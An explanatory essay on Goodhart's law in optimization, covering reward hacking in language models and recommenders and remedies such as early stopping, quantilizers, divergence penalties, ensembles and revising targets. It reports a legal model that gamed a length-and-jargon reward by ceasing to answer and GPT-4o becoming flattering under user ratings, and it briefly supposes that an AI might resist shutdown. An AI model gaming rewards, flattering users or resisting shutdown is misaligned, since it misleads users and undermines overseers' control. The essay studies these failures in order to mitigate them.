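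Liking and reposting both correlated with people's values (0.22 to 0.41). Replying did not (−0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans), probably because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but Epstein and colleagues note that X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At 27 times, replies would carry about two-thirds of the total weight if every other kind of engagement counted the same as a like.

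The figure of 27 comes from code that Twitter published in 2023, and X may have changed it before the audit. The engagement data are also limited to 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, so the result for replies probably depends on about 65 of them. The diagnosis that X puts too much weight on arguments is plausible but not established.

### A legal model that stopped answering

All of these targets had some connection with the goal, but in *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) ran a small experiment with a target that had almost none. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it for citing cases, using legal jargon and writing at length, but not for answering correctly.

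On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 7.2%. It fell because the model had mostly stopped answering, not because it gave more wrong answers. The share of responses with a properly formatted "yes" or "no" dropped from 90% to 10.9%. Sahoo and Shenk compare the model to a lawyer who sounds impressive but never commits to anything.

Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge a more mundane explanation, that many responses may have run out of room before reaching the answer. The model could write at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and its instructions told it to put the answer last. Its responses averaged 136 tokens early in training and 250 in the second half, because the reward increased with length up to about 308 words, more than would fit within the limit. Giving the trained model a higher limit would settle the question, but they leave that for future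 work.

They also offer a proof that avoiding an answer is the best strategy under such a reward, but on the proof's assumptions, a long essay that ends with "yes" scores exactly the same as one that doesn't. Leaving the answer out raises the score only if responses with answers tend to be shorter, or if the length limit forces a choice between the answer and more words.

The model also gave too few answers to show whether it became better or worse at law. After training, about 66% of the roughly 35 test responses that contained an answer were correct, compared with 56% before training. On a separate set of 84 questions, only five responses contained an answer, and one of those was correct.

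Over the first 45 steps of a 476-step training run, the reward rose while accuracy on those 84 questions fell, from 50% after 15 steps to 44% after 30 and 33% after 45. Accuracy showed no sign of improving early on, so this is probably mis-optimization, as one would expect from a reward that ignores correctness.

### How the failures combine

Wrong targets and excessive pressure often occur together. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* proposes that reward hacking comes from the interaction of a target that simplifies what people want, strong optimization, and a model and its judge adapting to each other. This is still a hypothesis. Sorting the cases above by how the failures combined also takes some interpretation, because the people who ran the trials and platforms did not describe them in these terms.

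An omission from a target can be harmless until the target is pushed hard. The legal model's reward didn't depend on whether a response contained an answer. This hardly mattered while responses were short, because nine out of ten contained one anyway, but it became a serious problem once the reward for length had pushed responses up against the limit. ACCORD may be similar. HbA1c doesn't measure weight gain, severe low blood sugar or the strain of taking several drugs, and all of these probably harmed patients less when doctors aimed for 7.5% than when they aimed below 6%. However, nobody has shown that any of them caused the extra deaths.

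A target can also combine several signals, one of which is bad. Replies may be the bad signal on X, and user ratings were in GPT-4o's training once they had enough influence. Optimizing the whole target less hard is a crude response because it reduces the benefit from the good signals along with the harm from the bad one. The weight on one signal can be changed separately from how hard the whole target is optimized, and people who say that a system "over-optimized for engagement" may mean that either was too high.

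Which label fits then depends on what one calls the target. If the target is the user ratings, and pressure is the weight that training gives them, the invented ChatGPT example is over-optimization, because a little weight helps and a lot does harm. If the target is the whole mixture at weight 2, the example is mis-optimization, because the flattering answer scores highest from the start. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first leads more directly to a solution.

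Optimization can also change the people it serves, so a target that suited them at first no longer does. Epstein and colleagues suspect that this happens on X. A user replies angrily to a post, the algorithm treats the reply as a sign of interest and shows more posts like it, and the user has more to be angry about. They stress that an experiment would have to test whether this loop exists.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulated recommender shows that such a loop can arise from a single error. The measure in the simulation represented the user's original taste exactly, but was wrong about how fast recommendations would change it. After five recommendations, the content already shown made up half of the user's current taste, while the measure estimated only one-eleventh. Testing on a fixed record of past behaviour would not reveal the error, because the tastes in an old record can't respond to a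 new algorithm.

Such changes can also distort the comparison used to detect them. Milli and colleagues point out that people who post on Twitter may learn to write what the algorithm promotes, and that users tend to follow accounts it has shown them. Over time, both would make the recent posts from followed accounts look more like the algorithm's choices. The audit used those recent posts as its baseline, so it may have understated the algorithm's total effect. However, Milli and colleagues also cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking for up to three months had no significant effect on how users felt about the other political side, though that experiment couldn't detect any effect on what people chose to post.

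Finally, fixing one failure can hide the other. In the earlier worked example, the goal was 10x − x². Adding a bad ingredient that subtracts 2 for every unit of pressure makes it 8x − x². Suppose the optimizer is at x = 8.

| What somebody changes | Pressure | Value of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 0 |
| Reduces the pressure | 4 | 16 |
| Removes the bad ingredient | 8 | 16 |
| Does both | 5 | 25 |

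Either change alone raises the goal from 0 to 16, which looks like a complete success. Someone who only reduced the pressure would conclude that the target had been fine, and someone who only removed the ingredient would conclude the same about the pressure. Both would miss another 9 points and have little reason to look for them.

OpenAI's rollback is a mild example. It removed the new rating signal along with every other change in the update, so it restored the model's earlier behaviour but didn't show which change was responsible or whether giving the ratings less weight would have been an improvement.

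In another part of the Twitter audit, Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's roughly twenty posts by whether the user wanted to see more like them. The resulting feed was less angry and less hostile than the algorithm's, which seems to show that stated preferences were the better target. But nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's *own* side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and fewer posts came from people on the other side. The pool may have contained few polite posts from them, since it was so small and half of it had been picked for engagement. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile posts, hostility fell sharply and the feed no longer leaned further towards the reader's own side.

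## Which remedy fits which failure?

Some remedies limit optimization pressure. A developer can stop training early, cap the number of outputs a system draws, penalize it for moving far from where it began, or restrict what it can do. Satisficing, or taking the first acceptable option, also limits pressure. Other remedies change the target, for example by correcting its errors, adding more judges, or rewriting it as circumstances change.

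Wahi's two invented proxies show how each kind of remedy affects each failure. Under best-of-n, proxy A led to over-optimization because it overrated two rare outputs, and proxy B led to mis-optimization because it overrated the most common output, which was worthless. The table adds an improved version of each proxy. The improved A scores the more common of its two overrated outputs correctly but still overrates the other. The improved B scores the worthless output correctly.

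| Value of the goal | 1 draw | 2 draws | 8 draws | 64 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy A | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Proxy A, improved | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Proxy B | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Proxy B, improved | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Stopping at eight draws works well for proxy A, leaving the goal at more than twice its baseline. With proxy B, stopping at two draws instead of eight preserves a little value, but the result is still worse than not using the proxy.

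Improving proxy A moves the turning point from 8 draws to 16 and the break-even point from about 87 draws to about 269, but the remaining error still eventually dominates. Improving proxy B removes the problem, but only because the improved proxy ranks all five outputs correctly. Designers can rarely achieve that when a system has more than five possible outputs.

### A rule for stopping early

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) derived a rule for when to stop training that doesn't require measuring the goal along the way. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. These frequencies work like coordinates, so each policy is a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, usually in many more than three dimensions. A policy's average reward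 is a weighted sum of its frequencies, so the direction in which a reward function rises fastest is the same everywhere in the solid.

The proxy and the true reward usually point in different directions. If the angle between them is less than 90°, a policy that starts inside the gem and moves straight in the proxy's direction also gains true reward. Eventually it reaches a face of the gem and can only slide along it. Sliding still raises the proxy, but more slowly, and it may lower the true reward. Each new face turns the policy further from the proxy's direction, so the true reward is more likely to fall as optimization pressure increases.

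Suppose the designer believes the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward is at most θ, and the policy is now moving at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. In the worst case, the true reward's direction is θ away from the proxy's, on the side opposite the policy's, so the policy is moving at an angle of φ + θ to it. The true reward then falls only if φ + θ is more than 90°, or equivalently, if cos φ is less than sin θ.

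The designer can check this because cos φ is the proxy's rate of increase per unit of movement, divided by its fastest possible rate. Training should stop when that fraction drops below sin θ, which is 17% when θ is 10°, 50% when it is 30°, and 87% when it is 60°.

If the true angle is at most θ, the true reward never falls before this point. If the proxy's rate of gain declines steadily, as it usually should, no other stopping point on the path has a better worst case. The paper states the rule for angles up to 180°, but it works only up to 90°, so it doesn't protect against a target that was wrong from the start. At 120°, for example, sin θ is again 0.87, so the rule would let a policy move straight in the proxy's direction even though the true reward could be falling from the first step.

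Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases without the rule, and never fell with it. But the rule also prevented gains that further training would have brought. The average loss of true reward ranged from about 10% in randomly generated worlds to about 44% in grids with a cliff.

The loss is large because the rule is pessimistic. It stops training as soon as the true reward *might* fall, although the reward would keep rising under most of the possible true reward functions. According to a line fitted to the runs where true reward declined, stopping early helped on average only if the decline would have exceeded about a fifth of the gap between the lowest and highest possible true reward.

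The designer also has to supply θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the amount of training data or from a sample of expert judgments. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, training stops sooner than it needs to. Other limits on optimization pressure have the same difficulty. Aouad's rule for setting a KL budget, for example, depends on how much of the preference data is relevant, which nobody knows.

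### Choosing from what people already do

A *quantilizer* limits how far a system can depart from behaviour that people already trust. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains the problem using an agent that has to make money on the stock market and has no goal of avoiding a crash. If crashing the market were the most profitable plan, a maximizer would choose it.

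A quantilizer starts instead from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the trades that competent people make. It ranks these by expected profit and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, it ignores the bottom 90% of the distribution. The probabilities must still add up to 1, so each action in the top 10% becomes ten times as likely as before, and no action's probability can rise by more than that.

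This bounds the expected harm. Suppose an action a has probability D(a) in the trusted distribution and does harm h(a), which is never negative. The quantilizer takes the action with probability at most D(a)/q, so its expected harm is at most the sum of h(a)D(a)/q over all actions, which is 1/q times the expected harm of the trusted distribution. If people's trades crash the market one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will crash it at most one time in 100,000, however profitable a crash would be.

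Best-of-n has a similar bound, because drawing n outputs makes each one at most n times as likely, but a quantilizer achieves a higher expected score under the same limit. *When to use quantilization* explains that any method with a higher expected score than the quantilizer must make some action more than 1/q times as likely as in the trusted distribution. With Wahi's proxy A, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 averages 0.85, compared with 0.81 for best-of-ten.

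The bound is useless if the trusted distribution often does harm. In Wahi's example, half of the ordinary outputs are the worthless one that proxy B overrates. With q = 0.1, the bound is ten times that frequency, which is more than 100%, and the quantilizer would produce only the worthless output. The bound is also useless if q is very small. If people cause a disaster one time in 1,000 and q is 0.001, the bound allows the quantilizer to cause it every time.

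The bound also weakens when a system makes a series of decisions. If a disaster takes two bad choices in a row, and the system quantilizes each choice separately with q = 0.1, the disaster can become 100 times as likely. With six choices, the factor is a million. Ranking whole plans instead of single steps avoids this, but requires a trusted distribution over those plans.

A less obvious problem is that the proof assumes the target leaves out only harms, not benefits. Suppose instead that half of the trusted actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100. The hidden effects average zero, so the distribution looks harmless, but the top tenth might come entirely from the harmful half. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proved that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation of the trusted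 distribution guarantees anything. If hidden losses have a limit but hidden gains do not, either imitation or full optimization has a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three games, using recordings of human play as the trusted distribution. In one, the goal was to drive a car to a finish line, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right. A full optimizer stayed on the right-hand hill and never finished. In another, the goal was to make a one-legged robot hop forwards, but the proxy rewarded leaning forwards, so the optimizer's robot fell over. The third was pinball, with a hidden penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers.

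Quantilizers did better than full optimizers in all three games. But they clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, and only at q = 0.01. In the other two games they did slightly worse than imitation, so the target added nothing useful. Pinball was the only game in which the theoretical guarantee applied, which suggests that the guarantee is a poor guide to where quantilizers will do well. Carey notes that the systems learned from a limited number of recordings and imitated them imperfectly, so the results also reflect those errors.

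### Staying where the proxy works

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as occurring when a proxy correlates positively with the true reward under a base policy, but optimizing the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy earns. In their simulations, this happened because optimized policies reached situations, such as cars waiting forever on a ramp, that the base policy almost never met and in which the correlation no longer held. Their remedy, derived from this definition, is to penalize a policy for visiting such situations.

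They proved that the true reward rises by at least

(P − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

where P is the rise in the proxy and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between how often the new policy and the base policy visit each situation. P and the rise in true reward are both in standard deviations under the base policy. Suppose r is 0.8. If a policy raises the proxy by 1 with a divergence of 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If the same rise in the proxy takes a divergence of 4, the formula gives −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

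The usual penalty in language model training applies to individual choices instead of the situations they lead to. In the insulin simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time made nearly the same choices as the base policy, but the differences added up until the patient's blood sugar was far outside the healthy range. Penalizing unusual blood sugar levels prevented this. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

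Laidlaw and colleagues also trained policies directly on the true reward, which shows how much improvement over the base policy was available. With the best penalty, training on the proxy achieved about 85% of that improvement in the traffic and insulin simulators, but only about a fifth in the pandemic simulator, where the proxy left out the political cost of some restrictions. The penalty kept the policy from exploiting this omission but didn't supply the missing information.

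These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a designer often can't measure. The theorem also requires a positive correlation. If the target is wrong from the start, staying close to the base policy only limits the damage.

### More judges and fresh feedback

A designer who doesn't know where a reward model's errors are can train several reward models and trust a high score only if they all agree. Neth cites a 2023 paper by Coste and colleagues which reports that such *ensembles* help reduce over-optimization. They help less when the models make the same mistakes.

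Suppose a bad answer has a 1% chance of getting a high score from any one reward model. If a system scores 100 bad answers with one model, there is a 63% chance that at least one will get a high score. If the system instead uses the lowest score from three models, a bad answer must get a high score from all three. The chance that at least one of the 100 does so is about one in 10,000, if the models' mistakes are independent.

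But the models may have learned from the same people, who perhaps preferred long answers. If all three models share one mistake in ten, the chance is about 10%, and it returns to 63% when the system considers 1,000 bad answers. The ensemble lets the system consider ten times as many bad answers before it runs the same risk, but doesn't remove the risk.

Wahi raises the same concern about panels of AI judges, which may all favor long answers or familiar phrases. Repeatedly optimizing against one panel, Wahi adds, can expose the blind spots its members share. An ensemble also does little to correct a wrong target. Three models that predict clicks will predict them more reliably than one, but they still won't measure whether users benefit. Neth points out that even a set of proxies can miss features that nobody can measure.

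Fresh feedback can reveal errors that all the models share, because optimization makes rare mistakes common enough to notice. Proxy A overrates two outputs, which together make up about 4 of every 100 ordinary outputs but 93 of every 100 at 64 draws, so judges who look at the optimized outputs can hardly miss the problem. Gao's formula also predicts that retraining the proxy during a run will postpone the turning point. With proxy B, the worthless output makes up half of the ordinary sample, so judges could find the error before any optimization.

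Retraining on a repaired proxy can also fail, because the system then optimizes against the new version and may exploit a different error in it. And new feedback can't correct a fault in the judges. OpenAI would not have learned from more thumbs-up ratings that GPT-4o was too flattering, because many users liked the flattery.

### Changing the target along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two ways to make an incomplete target safe. The first is to forbid the optimizer to change anything the target leaves out. Then, if the target weighs its own features as people do, every gain in the target is also a gain in the goal. But the designer would have to protect a long list of features, many of which nobody has thought of.

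The second remedy is to keep changing the target. At regular intervals, people check the state of the world and either switch the optimizer off or give it a new target, made up of the features that currently add most to the goal per unit of resource. This provably improves the goal at every stage, provided the optimizer wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with how often people check on it.

Neither method necessarily reaches the best possible state, but combining them does. Each new target covers the features that currently add most and least to the goal per unit of resource, while the other features stay fixed. In the earlier content recommender example, with the same resource limit, the goal is 17.6 if revenue, engagement, diversity and well-being start at 1, 4, 5 and 7.6. Revenue, the lowest, adds most per unit of resource and well-being, the highest, adds least, so the first target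 is their sum. Optimizing it brings both to 5.4 and raises the goal to 19.9. The next target is the sum of well-being and engagement, and optimizing it raises the goal to 19.97, close to the maximum of 20.

Neth objects that this method needs the measurements that people lacked when they resorted to a proxy. The example supports this objection. The designers chose a proxy because they could hardly measure well-being, yet the first target includes it. People must also know how much each feature contributes to the goal at every stage, and must hold constant some features they may be unable to observe. Neth argues that if they could do all this, it isn't clear why they would use a proxy at all.

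The objection is decisive for features that nobody can measure, but weaker for those that are expensive to measure. A company can't ask every user every day how the service affects their life, but it could survey a few thousand each quarter, use the results to revise the target, and rely on cheap proxies between surveys.

Karwowski and colleagues describe a similar method for reinforcement learning. The system optimizes a proxy until their stopping rule applies, the designer obtains a better estimate of the true reward, and training continues with the new proxy. They proved that this leads to the best policy if the estimates can become as accurate as necessary, but they haven't tested it. The method is attractive because the designer needs more information only when the proxy is no longer accurate enough to show which changes would improve the policy.

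### How much time should go into the target?

Time spent improving a target leaves less time to pursue it. A toy model gives a rough idea of how to divide the time. Suppose the result is proportional to the time spent pursuing the target, and each doubling of the time spent improving the target makes the result 10% better.

If a fraction r of the time goes into thinking, the result is proportional to (1 − r) × r^0.1375, where the exponent means that doubling r multiplies the second factor by 1.1. The result is greatest when 0.1375/r = 1/(1 − r), which gives r = 0.1375/1.1375, or about 12%. An assistant with an hour to arrange a trip should therefore spend about seven minutes finding out what the executive cares about.

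Any share between 3% and 30% gives at least 90% of the best result, so the exact figure isn't important. The best share also depends on the assumed benefit, and would be about 21% if each doubling improved the result by 20%.

In the model, more pursuit always helps, so it leaves out both over-optimization and mis-optimization. If the assistant has misheard the name of the city, one minute of checking it helps more than the other 59. This is a good reason to do some of the thinking before starting, and more when the plans begin to look strange.

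### What does caution cost?

People who limit optimization pressure can lose a great deal by stopping too soon. In the earlier table of Gao's best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at 1.00 with about 150 draws. It is 0.64 with 4 draws and 0.66 with 60,000, so stopping at 4 is slightly worse than going 400 times past the peak. In Karwowski's simulations, about four runs in five showed no rise and fall in reward, so stopping early could only reduce their reward. The loss can be greater when options differ enormously. If the best health programme saves 300 times as many lives as a typical one, a funder who takes the first acceptable programme may miss nearly all the good they could have done.

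Hard optimization makes sense when the target is practically the same as the goal. A player in the final of a chess tournament wants to win, knows all the rules, and has little reason to settle for a fairly good move. It can also make sense when the target is imperfect but the possible losses are small and the possible gains large, as in Carey's theorem about limited hidden losses. A hard search is much safer if it only produces suggestions. The executive's assistant could list every way of crossing the city, including the skydive, as long as a sensible person chose from the list.

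When nobody knows where the turning point is, the right amount of caution depends on how bad overshooting would be. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be 10x − x², which peaks at x = 5, or 10x − x²/2, which peaks at x = 10.

| Pressure x | Goal if the peak is at 5 | Goal if the peak is at 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 37.5 | 31.3 |
| 6.7 | 22 | 44 | 33 |
| 10 | 0 | 50 | 25 |

A pessimist stops at 5, which guarantees at least 25. Someone who faces many such choices and cares about the average should continue to about 6.7. Going to 10 is a mistake for both, although it would turn out best half the time.

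Measuring the goal along the way would show which remedy fits. Neth discusses "chill optimization", a strategy of pursuing the best available proxy until the goal starts to fall, then looking for a better one. It requires knowing only whether things are getting better or worse, not how good they are. Neth argues that even this is hard to know if the goal depends on things nobody can measure, effects are slow to appear, or something else is affecting the goal at the same time.

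Delay alone can do a lot of damage. Suppose the goal is 10x − x², where x is the pressure, which rises by one unit a month, and measurements of the goal arrive three months late. The goal peaks at 25 in month five, but the first measurement showing a fall arrives in month nine, when the goal has already dropped to 9. If the pressure had risen by one unit every three months, the goal would still have been at 21 when that measurement arrived, but reaching the peak would have taken 15 months instead of five.

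Neth adds that officials may have legal or institutional reasons to continue with a failing policy, and that an AI system might resist being switched off. But where stopping is easy and reversible, there is less need to stop in advance. A developer who saves a copy of a model every few hundred steps can train well past the turning point, then find the best copy and go back to it, though this wastes some computing time.
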